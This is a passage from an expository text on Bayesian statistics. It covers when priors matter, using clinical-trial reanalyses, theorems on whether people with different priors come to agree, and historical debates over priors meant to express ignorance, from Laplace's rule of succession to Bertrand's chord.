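A parcel on a kitchen scale meets these conditions easily. Suppose the scale's errors have a standard deviation of 5 g. Before weighing the parcel, someone guesses 2 kg, give or take 500 g, and the scale then reads 2,300 g. The reading leaves values from about 2,280 to 2,320 g plausible. Over that range the guesser's prior density changes by only 5%, and its peak is about 1.2 times its value there. The posterior mean is 2,299.97 g. A friend who had guessed 3 kg, with the same spread, gets 2,300.07 g. Neither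 prior was flat overall, but both were close to flat over those 40 g, so guesses a kilogram apart gave almost the same posterior mean.

The conditions can be made exact. Take the posterior that a flat prior would give, and choose a range that contains all of it except a small fraction α. Suppose that within this range the actual prior density varies by a factor of at most 1 + β, and that outside the range it is never more than K times its lowest value inside. Then the actual posterior puts at most

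Kα/(1 − α)

of its probability outside the range. For any set of values inside the range, the actual posterior probability divided by the flat-prior one lies between

1/[(1 + β)(1 − α) + Kα] and (1 + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.0001, β = 0.05 and K = 100, at most about 1% of the probability lies outside, and no probability inside is off by more than 6% of its value. K can be this large because the data have already made the outside values so improbable. The statistics textbook section *Locally uniform priors* gives that name to priors of this kind, for which the posterior is just the likelihood rescaled to a total of 1.

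A large sample does not guarantee that the conditions hold. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, a flat prior gives a posterior with about 96% of its probability between 0.67 and 0.73. Over that range the density of Beta(1, 9) falls by a factor of 5, and that of Beta(50, 50) by a factor of about 280, so Beta(50, 50) still lowers the estimate by 0.018. That is small for most purposes but larger than the posterior standard deviation of 0.014, so the choice of prior matters when a precise estimate is needed.

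When an event is rare, the choice between weak priors can change the posterior substantially even if the sample is large. Suppose that 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain serious side effect. Under Beta(1, 1), the posterior mean risk is 1 in 1,002. Under Beta(½, ½), which counts as a single observation, it is 1 in 2,002. If a million more people took the drug, one analyst would expect about 1,000 cases and the other about 500. The second prior is far from constant where the likelihood is concentrated, because its density rises without limit as the risk approaches zero.

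Stable estimation also fails if the prior breaks Cromwell's rule by giving zero probability to the values that the data favour. In a model with many parameters, a large data set may contain very little information about one of them. The FDA gives this as a case where a supposedly uninformative prior can strongly affect the estimates. Stable estimation does not apply to testing whether a coin is exactly fair, because such a test puts a lump of prior probability on ½. The prior can also dominate when there is hardly any evidence, as with how readily life arises on planets like Earth. More data will usually satisfy the conditions for stable estimation eventually, but an analyst has to check whether the data in hand do.

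### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

Pfizer and BioNTech planned a Bayesian analysis in advance for their 2020 COVID-19 vaccine trial. They gave the vaccine to half of the more than 43,000 participants and a placebo to the other half. Among participants with no sign of earlier infection, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with confirmed COVID-19 at least a week after the second dose.

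Vaccine efficacy, VE, is 1 minus the rate of illness in the vaccine group divided by the rate in the placebo group. The companies put their prior on a different quantity, the probability θ that a given case comes from the vaccine group. If the groups are the same size and people are followed for equally long, the two are related by

θ = (1 − VE)/(2 − VE)

θ is ½ for a useless vaccine, 0.4118 for one with 30% efficacy, and 0 for a perfect one. Each case is like a coin toss, so the beta-binomial formula applies.

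The protocol's prior was Beta(0.700102, 1). Gasparini (2024), in *On Some Modeling Issues in Estimating Vaccine Efficacy*, explains where the odd first parameter probably came from. With the second parameter set to 1, a prior mean of exactly 0.7/1.7 gives a first parameter of 0.7, but rounding the mean to 0.4118 before solving gives 0.700102.

The protocol called this prior pessimistic because its mean corresponds to an efficacy of 30%, the level the vaccine had to beat. Senn (2021), a statistician who specializes in clinical trials, questions that description and thinks the prior "clearly does not reflect what anybody believed". The prior has a median efficacy of 41%, and gives a 38% probability that the vaccine makes people more likely to fall ill and a 19% probability that it is more than 90% effective. Gasparini agrees that the companies expected better than 30%, but thinks a company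 may reasonably start from a more pessimistic prior than it believes, so that nobody can accuse it of biasing the analysis in its own favour.

Their dispute hardly affects the result, because the prior counts as 1.7 cases against 170 real ones. The posterior is Beta(8.7, 163). *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis for the BNT162b2 COVID-19* (Ji and Yuan, 2026) reproduces the published interval from this posterior and repeats the calculation with a prior a tenth as strong. The table adds two skeptics who think the vaccine is as likely to do harm as good. One skeptic's prior counts as 10 cases and the other's as 100.

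| Prior for θ | Strength, in cases | Posterior mean efficacy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.07, 0.1), from Ji and Yuan | 0.17 | 95.0% | 90.8% to 97.9% |
| Beta(0.7, 1), from the protocol | 1.7 | 94.6% | 90.3% to 97.6% |
| Beta(5, 5), mild skeptic | 10 | 92.2% | 87% to 96% |
| Beta(50, 50), strong skeptic | 100 | 72.5% | 64% to 80% |

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% posterior probability. The strong skeptic began with a 4% probability that the vaccine was more than 30% effective, and the data made her almost certain that it was. At the final analysis, the trial required a posterior probability of at least 98.6% that efficacy exceeded 30%. A skeptic would need a prior worth about 400 imaginary cases, split evenly between the groups, to stop the vaccine from meeting that requirement.

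The choice of prior does affect the estimate of how well the vaccine works, since the strong skeptic's interval does not overlap with the protocol's. She has the same problem as the doctor whose patients averaged 180. Her prior led her to expect about 85 of the 170 cases in the vaccine group, and the 8 observed are more than seven standard deviations below that. She would do better to ask what was wrong with her prior than to accept the resulting estimate of 72.5%.

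### ECMO for failing lungs

The evidence was much weaker in the EOLIA trial, which tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The 249 patients had very severe acute lung failure. Within 60 days, 35% of those assigned to early ECMO had died, compared with 46% of those assigned to ordinary ventilation. The p-value was 0.09, so the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and doctors disagreed about what to conclude. One editorial held that using ECMO routinely was no better than keeping it for emergencies, and another that routine ECMO probably had some benefit.

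In *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*, Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the trial under a range of priors. They measured the effect by the relative risk, the risk of death with early ECMO divided by the risk without it, so a value below 1 indicates a benefit. They expressed the strength of their enthusiastic and skeptical priors as imaginary earlier trials, and built another prior from real earlier studies.

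| Prior | Relative risk (95% credible interval) | Probability of any benefit | Probability that relative risk is below 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally informative | 0.78 (0.56 to 1.04) | 96% | 18% |
| Moderately enthusiastic: 264 patients, relative risk 0.78 | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96) | 99% | 8% |
| Strongly skeptical: 264 patients, relative risk 1.0 | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 88% | 0% |
| Based on earlier studies | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.94) | 99% | 48% |

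The skeptic's estimate follows almost exactly from the formula for a normal mean. The priors are normal on the log relative risk, where 0 means no effect. The skeptic's prior counts as an imaginary trial of 264 patients, which gets slightly more weight than the real trial of 249, so the skeptic's estimate should be a little under halfway from no effect to the trial's result. That gives a relative risk of about 0.885, and the full analysis gave 0.88.

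The probability that ECMO saves some lives is high under every prior, from 88% to 99%. The probability that it cuts the risk of death by at least a third, the effect the investigators designed the trial to detect, ranges from 0% to 48%. The moderate enthusiast's prior is concentrated around a smaller benefit, so she gives such a large effect less probability than the person with the minimally informative prior does. A hospital deciding whether to pay for the machines might care most about a benefit in between, such as saving at least 2 patients in every 100, and the probability of that ranges from 78% to 98%.

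Goligher and colleagues chose their priors after the result was known. *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation* criticizes the analysis as unplanned and the priors as very flexible, and would use it only to suggest hypotheses. This objection matters most for the 48%, which depends on earlier studies, two of them not randomized. When Goligher and colleagues cut the weight of those studies by up to 90%, the probability of some benefit stayed above 90%, but the probability of a very large benefit remained low. The objection matters less for the 88%, because a normal prior centred on no effect, however strong, cannot bring the probability of benefit below one half when the data point towards benefit. A critic would have to expect ECMO to do harm to get a probability that low.

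Other doubts about EOLIA concern the likelihood. According to *Extracorporeal Gas Exchange for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, 28% of the patients in the comparison group became so ill that doctors gave them ECMO as a rescue treatment. The trial therefore compared early ECMO with a policy of using it late if necessary, and every probability in the table refers to that comparison, whichever prior produced it.

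## Do people with different priors come to agree?

Suppose one person gives a hypothesis odds of 1 to 1 and another gives it odds of 1 to 1,000. They then see the same series of independent observations, each favoring the hypothesis by a Bayes factor of 2.

| Observations | First person | Second person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9 |
| 5 | 97.0% | 3.1% | 93.9 |
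| 10 | 99.9% | 50.6% | 49.3 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Each observation doubles both people's odds, so the first person's odds stay 1,000 times the second's. Their probabilities still converge, because both approach 1 as the odds grow. The gap between their probabilities nearly doubles before it shrinks, so two people can seem to be moving apart while they are on their way to agreement.

After 20 observations the two people agree for most purposes. But the first puts the chance that the hypothesis is false at one in a million, and the second puts it at one in a thousand. If a disaster would follow from the hypothesis being false, they would pay very different amounts to insure against it.

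Real observations rarely all support the same hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin lands heads two times in three, and the rival is that it does so one time in three. Each head has a Bayes factor of 2 and each tail a factor of ½, so a tail cancels a head. If the first hypothesis is true, heads will lead by 10 after about 30 tosses, which brings someone who gave it a probability of one in a thousand to about even odds. Someone who started at one in a million would need about 60 tosses.

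### Three theorems

Doob's theorem, from the late 1940s, concerns a single person. Let π be her prior for a parameter θ, and πₙ her posterior after n observations. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from a distribution fixed by θ, and that different values of θ give different distributions. For every true value θ outside some set N with π(N) = 0, it concludes that, with probability 1,

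πₙ(U) → 1 for every neighbourhood U of θ

Diaconis and Freedman (1986) write in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that she can be sure her posterior will converge. But the theorem does not identify the values in N, and it does not guarantee convergence if the true value is one of them.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to a particular true value θ₀. It assumes that the model is correct, smooth and has a fixed number of parameters, and that the prior density is continuous and positive around θ₀. For a coin that has landed heads h times in n tosses, it concludes that the posterior approaches a normal distribution:

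posterior ≈ Normal(mean h/n, variance θ₀(1 − θ₀)/n)

The prior does not appear on the right-hand side, so any two people who meet the conditions end up with nearly the same posterior. Their posteriors are close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, follows a skeptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior as they watch a coin whose chance of heads is 0.65. Their estimates start at 0.11 and 0.89. After n tosses the estimates differ by 7/(n + 9), whatever the results, so after 600 tosses they are only 0.011 apart. The total variation distance between their posteriors falls more slowly, roughly as 5.85/√n. After 600 tosses it is still 0.23, which means they differ by 23 percentage points on the probability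 of some statement about the coin. It would take about 340,000 tosses for the distance to fall to 0.01.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that is directly about two people. It needs no true parameter, and the observations need not be independent. Let P and Q be the two people's probabilities for the whole endless sequence of observations x₁, x₂, and so on. The theorem assumes that Q rules out everything that P rules out:

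if P(A) = 0, then Q(A) = 0, for every event A

It concludes that, with Q-probability 1,

max over A of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0

where A now ranges over all events in the future observations (strictly, the maximum is a least upper bound). So the person with probabilities Q is certain that their forecasts will merge. If neither person rules out anything that the other thinks possible, both are certain of it.

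### Agreement about what is possible

The "probability 1" in these theorems is calculated from each person's own prior. In an exercise from QuantEcon, one person is sure that a coin does not favor heads and has a flat prior on the probability of heads from 0 to ½, while another has a flat prior from 0 to 1. The first is certain that they will come to agree. The second gives agreement a probability of 50%, because if the coin does favor heads, no number of tosses will persuade the first. Both people are coherent and have applied the theorem correctly.

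The condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem is strict enough to exclude the skeptic and the optimist's coin. The coin's long-run frequency was exactly 0.65, and both of their beta priors gave that value a probability of zero, as a beta prior does for every exact value. Their convergence follows instead from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

The Blackwell–Dubins proof also assumes countable additivity, which extends the addition rule for credences to infinite lists of propositions. Bruno de Finetti, a leading subjective Bayesian, rejected this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his counterexample, a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. Each ticket must get a credence of 0, since equal positive credences would add up to more than 1, yet some ticket is certain to win. Followers of de Finetti therefore cannot simply cite the 1962 theorem, although later work extends it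 to probabilities that satisfy only the ordinary addition rule.

### Priors that never find the truth

Statisticians call a prior consistent if the posterior closes in on the truth whatever the truth is. For a coin or an ordinary die, every prior that follows Cromwell's rule is consistent. This is not true for a die with infinitely many sides, which has an unknown probability for each positive integer.

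In 1963 David Freedman constructed a prior for this problem that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, which is geometric with parameter ¼. This distribution describes how many attempts it takes to get a first success when each attempt has a 1 in 4 chance. Yet as the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a different geometric distribution, with parameter ¾.

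This can happen because a neighbourhood, in the sense used here, restricts only finitely many of the probabilities. A distribution can match the truth on the first thousand integers and still be badly wrong about larger ones, which also appear in a long enough series. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that consistency follows from a stricter condition, under which the prior gives positive probability to distributions so close to the truth that each observation favours the truth over them, on average, by only a tiny amount.

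Freedman also showed that, in a topological sense of "most", most combinations of a prior and a true distribution are inconsistent. This does not contradict Doob's theorem, which measures the exceptions by the person's own prior. A set with zero probability under her prior can be large by another standard. Statisticians disagree about which standard matters. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, thinks no one has yet adequately answered Freedman's theorem. But Diaconis and Freedman themselves call inconsistency on a set of prior probability zero "an irrelevant nuisance" for someone whose prior really expresses her opinion.

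Bayesians had dismissed the 1963 example, saying that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman responded with an example using a prior that a practicing Bayesian had proposed. Someone measures a quantity many times, with errors that are symmetric around zero but otherwise of unknown shape. Her prior for the shape is a Dirichlet prior, a standard kind of prior over whole distributions, centred on the Cauchy curve, which looks like a normal curve with much heavier tails. For some error distributions with three humps, her estimate never settles on the true value, although the plain average of the measurements would. In large samples, her estimate is about equally likely to be near either of two points, which lie the same distance on either side of the true value.

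The estimate goes wrong because this prior makes her, in effect, fit a Cauchy curve to the data. In a simplified version, the errors are always +a or −a, with a greater than 1. The best-fitting Cauchy curve is then centred √(a² − 1) to either side of the truth, which is 1.73 units if a is 2. A slight surplus of errors on one side determines which of these two centres fits better, and the surplus keeps changing sides.

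The same prior is consistent, however, when the errors have a single peak, as most people would expect them to. For the infinite die, Freedman showed that a person can choose any prior for the first few probabilities and fill in the rest by a random rule that guarantees consistency. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) studied a regression problem with an unlimited number of yes-or-no characteristics. They found that one prior built from normal distributions was consistent for every truth, but that inconsistency was usual when the components were flat. In such problems, a detail of the prior chosen for mathematical convenience can determine whether the data eventually lead a person to the truth.

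Inconsistency also affects agreement between people. Diaconis and Freedman proved that, under mild conditions, a person's prior is consistent if and only if everyone else, whatever their priors, is sure that their forecasts will merge with hers. This merging is somewhat weaker than the kind in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. If her prior is inconsistent, someone with another coherent prior can foresee that their forecasts may never merge.

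### Is Bayesian inference brittle?

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives a more alarming result. In a typical model for a continuous quantity, changes that are arbitrarily small in total variation can move the posterior estimate to almost any value the original model allows. This holds however many observations there are, provided the measurements are precise enough. Two people with nearly identical assumptions and the same data could then reach opposite conclusions.

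Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, explain the result with four observations: 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. Their model is a family of beta curves with different means θ, and under a flat prior the posterior mean of θ is 0.26. If every curve with θ below 0.99 is changed so that its density is zero in a narrow notch around each observed value, those curves give the data a likelihood of zero, and the entire posterior moves above 0.99. This happens even if the notches are so narrow that the curves hardly change. In the original model, the probability of four values that low is about 10⁻³⁸ at θ = 0.99.

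They object that nobody could place the notches without first seeing the data, or believe in them afterwards. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, adds that real measurements have finite precision, and that a large enough class of priors will produce extreme answers in any problem. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior given the data, so the first objection would rule out the whole method. Finite precision removes the problem only if the measurements are coarse enough.

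Another of their examples shows what causes this result. They consider the chance that a quantity exceeds ¾, which their class of priors puts at ½ at most. They then require every candidate distribution to give the observed data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. If α is 1, the data favor no candidate over another, so the answer is stable but nobody learns anything. If α is 2, the highest possible posterior value is 0.8, and if α is 10, it is 0.99. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same figures, because the Bayes factor between two candidates can be as large as α². Odds of 1 to 1 can then become 4 to 1 (80%) or 100 to 1 (99%). So people who agree on nearly everything else can still disagree completely if nothing limits how much they differ about the probability of the observed data. In practice, most people write down their models before they see the data, which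 makes such finely tuned differences unlikely.

In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, an update on a statistics blog, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) considered changes to the prior that do not depend on the data. If a prior gives no probability to the region around the truth, moving a millionth of its probability there can be enough to make the posterior concentrate around the truth. In the comments, the statistician Christian Hennig asked why anyone would want a prior that excludes a serious candidate. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that Cromwell's rule solves the problem if the parameter has a bounded range and the model is correct, but argued that even a smooth prior is fragile if the model is wrong.

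A wrong model is a more realistic worry than notches, and it can also lead people to agree on something false. Suppose two people fit a normal curve to data whose true distribution has heavier tails. With enough data they will agree on the correct mean and standard deviation, but both may underestimate the chance of a value six standard deviations from the mean, by a factor of up to about 14 million.

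### When the same report drives people apart

The two people in the opening example agreed that each observation had a Bayes factor of 2. But people who disagree about whether to trust a source may also disagree about which hypothesis its report supports. Suppose an agency announces that a chemical is safe. One person thinks the announcement is three times as probable if the chemical is safe as if it is dangerous. Another suspects a cover-up and thinks it is three times as probable if the chemical is dangerous. If both start at even odds, their likelihood ratios of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 give them probabilities of 75% and 25% that the chemical is safe. Both have conditionalized correctly, and a second such announcement would move them further apart, to 90% and 10%.

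A long series of reports may never bring them to agree. Suppose the agency reports every year. The first person expects 75% of the reports to be reassuring if the chemical is safe and 25% if it is dangerous, and the second expects the reverse. If three quarters of the reports are reassuring, the first becomes practically certain that the chemical is safe, and the second that it is dangerous. Yet every year they make identical forecasts of the next report. This is compatible with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem because the theorem is about future observations, and in this example nobody ever observes whether the chemical is safe.

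The two people still disagree even if each has some doubt about the source. If each gives a 10% probability to the other's view of the agency, their probabilities move to 90% and 10% over the series and stay there. To agree, they need another kind of evidence, such as the health of people exposed to the chemical, or the agency's record on substances whose safety is now known.

### Aumann's theorem and the common prior

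Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors and the same evidence. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem covers the opposite case, in which two people have the same prior but different private evidence (QuantEcon). If their posteriors for a hypothesis are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

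To prove this, let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. M leaves open several possibilities for what the first person has seen, but her posterior for H is a under each of them. Averaging over the possibilities gives P(H | M) = a. The same argument for the second person gives P(H | M) = b. They share the prior P, so a = b.

For example, two doctors start with even odds that a patient has an infection. One sees a test result with a Bayes factor of 4 and moves to 80%. The other sees a result with a factor of ½ and moves to 33%. If they know each other's prior, and the tests are independent given the patient's condition, each can work out the other's Bayes factor from the stated probability, without a description of the test. Both then move to odds of 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, which is 67%.

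Without a common prior, the last step of the proof fails. If the doctors had started at 1 to 1 and 1 to 1,000, they could share every test result and still end at 2 to 1 and 2 to 1,000. So the theorem's relevance to real disagreements depends on whether people ought to have the same prior. Economists assume a common prior in many models. The economist John Harsanyi defended the assumption on the ground that differences in belief should come only from differences in information, though coherence alone does not require people to share a prior.

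In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson asked what a person should think about the causes of her own prior. Suppose a woman learns that she is more optimistic than her brother only because she inherited a gene that he did not. If the gene has nothing to do with how things will turn out, she has no reason to trust her prior over his. Hanson calls her beliefs about where priors come from a "pre-prior", and requires her prior to match her pre-prior updated on which priors everyone received. She must then believe that her prior would have been different only if the facts were likely to be different too. Two people who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must therefore have the same prior.

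On this view, people can rationally hold different priors only if they also disagree about how they acquired them. For example, each might think that her own education was the better guide to the truth. A critic can reply that a pre-prior is just another prior, that nobody has ever held one, and that coherence does not require two people to share it. Still, the argument is a challenge for anyone who admits that her prior is an accident of upbringing but keeps it anyway.

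### How long is the long run?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even where a merging theorem applies, agreement may take too long. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins whose chances of heads were drawn from the skeptic's Beta(1, 8) prior. The average total variation distance between the skeptic and the optimist was 0.49 after 500 tosses and still 0.30 after 2,000. The distance fell most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, which the optimist had thought almost impossible.

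One reply is to calculate how long agreement takes. For a die with a finite number of sides, *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) gives bounds on how closely posteriors must concentrate around the observed proportions. The bounds hold for every possible sequence of throws, so they do not depend on which sequences anyone assigns probability 1. But they cover only people whose priors all give at least some minimum probability to every reasonable range of values.

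Without such a minimum, no number of tosses is enough to bring everyone's estimates close together. The skeptic's and the optimist's estimates are within 0.01 of each other after 691 tosses, whatever the results. If their priors were Beta(100, 800) and Beta(800, 100), which have the same means but are a hundred times as strong, this would take 69,100 tosses.

Another reply treats long-run convergence as a minimum qualification for a prior. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected to such norms because they do not restrict what anyone believes in the short run, which is when people have to act. Defenders answer that other norms can be added to cover the short run. This is a reasonable use of the theorems, but it does not help two people who disagree now. They have to work out how much evidence their priors require and how soon it will arrive. If the coin were tossed once a year, 691 observations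 would take almost seven centuries.

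## Can a prior express ignorance?

If everyone who knew nothing about a question had to start from the same prior, any later disagreement could only come from differences in their evidence. The natural candidate is a prior that favours no possibility over another. The first argument for such a prior appears in Bayes' essay on the theorem.

### Bayes's table

In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes imagined a level square table on which a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere. Someone throws one ball and draws a line through the point where it stops, parallel to a side of the table. She then throws a second ball n times and counts a success whenever it stops to the left of the line. A friend who hears only the number of successes has to judge where the line is.

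The position of the line determines the chance of success, θ. The first ball was equally likely to stop anywhere, so θ has a flat prior. This follows from how the table works and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Bayes showed that after s successes in n throws, the posterior density is proportional to θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n−s), which in modern notation is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1).

Most unknown chances do not come from a ball on a table. Richard Price, the friend who sent the essay to the Royal Society, reported that Bayes first meant to assume a flat prior for them too. He then worried that the assumption "might not perhaps be looked upon by all as reasonable", and moved his case for it into a separate note, or scholium. If we know nothing about an event, he argues there, we have no reason to expect one number of successes in n trials rather than another. The table has exactly this property,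 because under a flat prior

P(s successes in n trials) = [n!/(s!(n − s)!)] × ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dθ = 1/(n + 1)

for every s from 0 to n. Bayes concludes that the rule for the table also applies to the unknown event.

Bayes's scholium spreads probability evenly over the possible numbers of successes, and only indirectly over θ, the chance of success on each trial. If every count is equally probable for every number of trials, the prior for θ must be flat. It is not enough for this to hold for a single number of trials. With one trial, for example, any prior with a mean of ½ makes success and failure equally probable.

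A prior meant to express ignorance could treat either the possible numbers of heads or the possible sequences of tosses as equally probable, and the two choices give different answers. Ten tosses of a coin can give 11 different numbers of heads, in 1,024 different sequences. Ten heads in a row therefore have a probability of 1/11 if the numbers are equally probable and 1/1,024 if the sequences are. After nine heads, the first prior gives another head a probability of 10/11, while the second gives it ½, however many heads have come before. George Boole, the English logician, raised this difficulty in 1854 with black and white balls in an urn, and Carnap struggled with the same choice a century later.

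### Laplace and the sunrise

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace based the whole theory of probability on equally possible cases, meaning cases that "we may be equally undecided about". *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the English translation of his 1814 book, defines a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided the cases are equally possible. Suppose that one of three urns holds only black balls and the other two only white. The probability that a ball from the third urn is black is 1/3, and it rises to 1/2 for someone who learns that the first urn holds white balls. John Maynard Keynes gave this reasoning its present name, the principle of indifference, in 1921.

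Laplace knew that the principle could give wrong answers. Jean d'Alembert had put the probability of getting at least one head in two throws of a coin at 2/3. He counted three cases: heads on the first throw, tails then heads, and tails twice. Laplace answered that the first case has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, so the correct figure is 3/4. He could rely on knowledge of how coins behave, but he had no such knowledge for an event whose chance θ is completely unknown, so he gave equal probability to every value of θ from 0 to 1.

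He could then work out the probability that the next trial will succeed. This is the average of θ over the posterior:

P(next success | s successes in n) = ∫ θ^(s+1) (1 − θ)^(n−s) dθ / ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dθ

For whole numbers a and b, the integral of θ^a (1 − θ)^b from 0 to 1 is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. The top integral is therefore (s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)! and the bottom one s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!. Almost everything cancels, leaving

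(s + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the rule of succession. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it gives 8/12, or about 0.667, the same posterior mean that the flat prior gave earlier.

Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. He took recorded history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. The calculation has been widely ridiculed. The example was already old, as Zabell explains in *The Rule of Succession* (1989). David Hume had written in 1739 that it would be ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise only probable. In his appendix to Bayes's essay, Price replied by imagining a person new to the world who, after seeing the sun return once, could give odds of 3 to 1 that the probability of its return was greater than one half.

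Those who ridicule Laplace mostly overlook his next sentence, where he adds that the odds are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what causes the days and seasons. Price similarly warned that his figures assumed total ignorance of nature. Both men were calculating how much confidence repetition alone can support, and neither thought that anyone's actual confidence in the sunrise rested only on repetition. Fienberg (2006) says in *Does it Make Sense to be an “Objective Bayesian”?* that neither Bayes nor Laplace offered his prior as a standard for impartial science, and notes that Laplace regarded probability as degree of belief.

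A more serious weakness is that a uniform prior can give general laws little or no probability, even when every observation fits them. Suppose an urn holds N balls, every possible number of black ones is equally probable, and the first n balls drawn are all black. The probability that the next ball is black is (n + 1)/(n + 2), as in Laplace's rule, however large N is. But the probability that all N are black is only (n + 1)/(N + 1). Zabell calculates from this formula that after 5,000 years of daily sunrises, the probability that the sun will rise every day for another 4,000 years is just 0.56. If the series is endless, the probability that the sun will always rise is zero, however many sunrises there have been.

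The flat prior causes this because it gives the hypothesis "all black" a probability of only 1/(N + 1) before the first draw, and zero when N is infinite. The rule breaks Cromwell's advice about the hypotheses that scientists care about most. In 1919, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving the two extremes, "always" and "never", their own probabilities. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau describe a rule of this kind, published by the biologist Haldane in 1932, in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*. Such priors allow evidence to support a law, but somebody has to decide how much probability to set aside for it, and ignorance alone cannot determine that amount.

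### Is anyone that ignorant?

John Venn, a Victorian logician and the rule's best-known critic, gave examples in which past successes make another success less likely. Each time a child finds a chocolate in a box, for instance, the next search is a little more likely to fail. Laplace's defenders can reply that we know about boxes of chocolates, and the rule is only for people who know nothing.

Zabell thinks this defence fails because anybody who understands the description of an event already knows something about it. The economist William Stanley Jevons had tried to avoid this problem by using a nonsense word. He held that the proposition "a platythliptic coefficient is positive" has a probability of ½. Keynes pointed out that we know what "coefficient" and "positive" mean. He asked whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of ½ for somebody who knows no Arabic.

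Boole's other complaint was that observing nature may not resemble drawing balls from an urn. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson and, later, de Finetti replaced this comparison with a precise condition. A person must judge the results exchangeable, meaning that she thinks a given set of results equally probable in any order. Someone who judges coin tosses exchangeable can treat them as draws from an urn of unknown composition, but her prior for that composition need not be flat.

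Johnson also extended the rule to more than two outcomes. If there are k possible outcomes and one of them has occurred s times in n trials, the probability that it occurs on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + k). Suppose someone draws one marble from a bag and it is red. If she divides the possibilities into red and not red, the probability that the next marble is red is 2/3. If she divides them into red, blue and green, the probability is 1/2, even though her evidence is the same.

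### The square

With a continuous quantity, the choice of list becomes a choice of scale. Suppose somebody knows only that the side of a square is between 1 and 4 cm. If her prior is flat on length, the probability that the side is less than 2 cm is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. But she is just as ignorant about the area, which lies between 1 and 16 cm². A side below 2 cm means an area below 4 cm², and a flat prior on area gives this a probability of (4 − 1)/(16 − 1), or 1/5. If the square is one face of a cube, a flat prior on volume gives (8 − 1)/(64 − 1), or 1/9.

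These priors conflict because squaring stretches the scale unevenly. When a quantity x is re-expressed as y, the density changes by the rule

p(y) = p(x) × |dx/dy|

A flat density of 1/3 on a square's side length becomes a density of 1/(6√A) on its area A, which is four times as high at 1 cm² as at 16 cm². Someone who uses this prior is claiming that the area is more likely to lie in a range of small values than in an equally wide range of large ones.

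In the 1920s, the statistician R. A. Fisher objected that Bayes's and Laplace's flat prior depends on how one describes the unknown chance. An angle φ, where sin φ = 2θ − 1, describes a chance θ equally well, but a flat prior on φ corresponds to a Beta(½, ½) prior on θ. This Beta prior, which Jeffreys later derived from a general rule, gives a 20% probability that θ is below 0.1, twice as much as the flat prior on θ. After one success in one trial, it puts the probability of another at ¾ instead of 2/3.

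Enough data will usually make such differences trivial, and for the square a single measurement with a ruler would be enough. The differences can persist when an event is rare. For the side effect that no one in 1,000 patients had, these two priors gave risks that differed by a factor of two. Bayes's scholium partly avoids Fisher's objection, because a count of seven successes in ten trials is the same whether one describes the chance by θ or φ. But this argument doesn't apply to the square, which involves no repeated trials.

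### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous puzzle of this kind in 1889. He asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits exactly inside the circle.

| What is equally probable | When the chord is longer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every distance of the chord from the centre | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
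| Every point on the circumference, for each end of the chord | With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other end falls on the opposite third of the circumference | 1/3 |
| Every point inside the circle, for the middle of the chord | The middle falls in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

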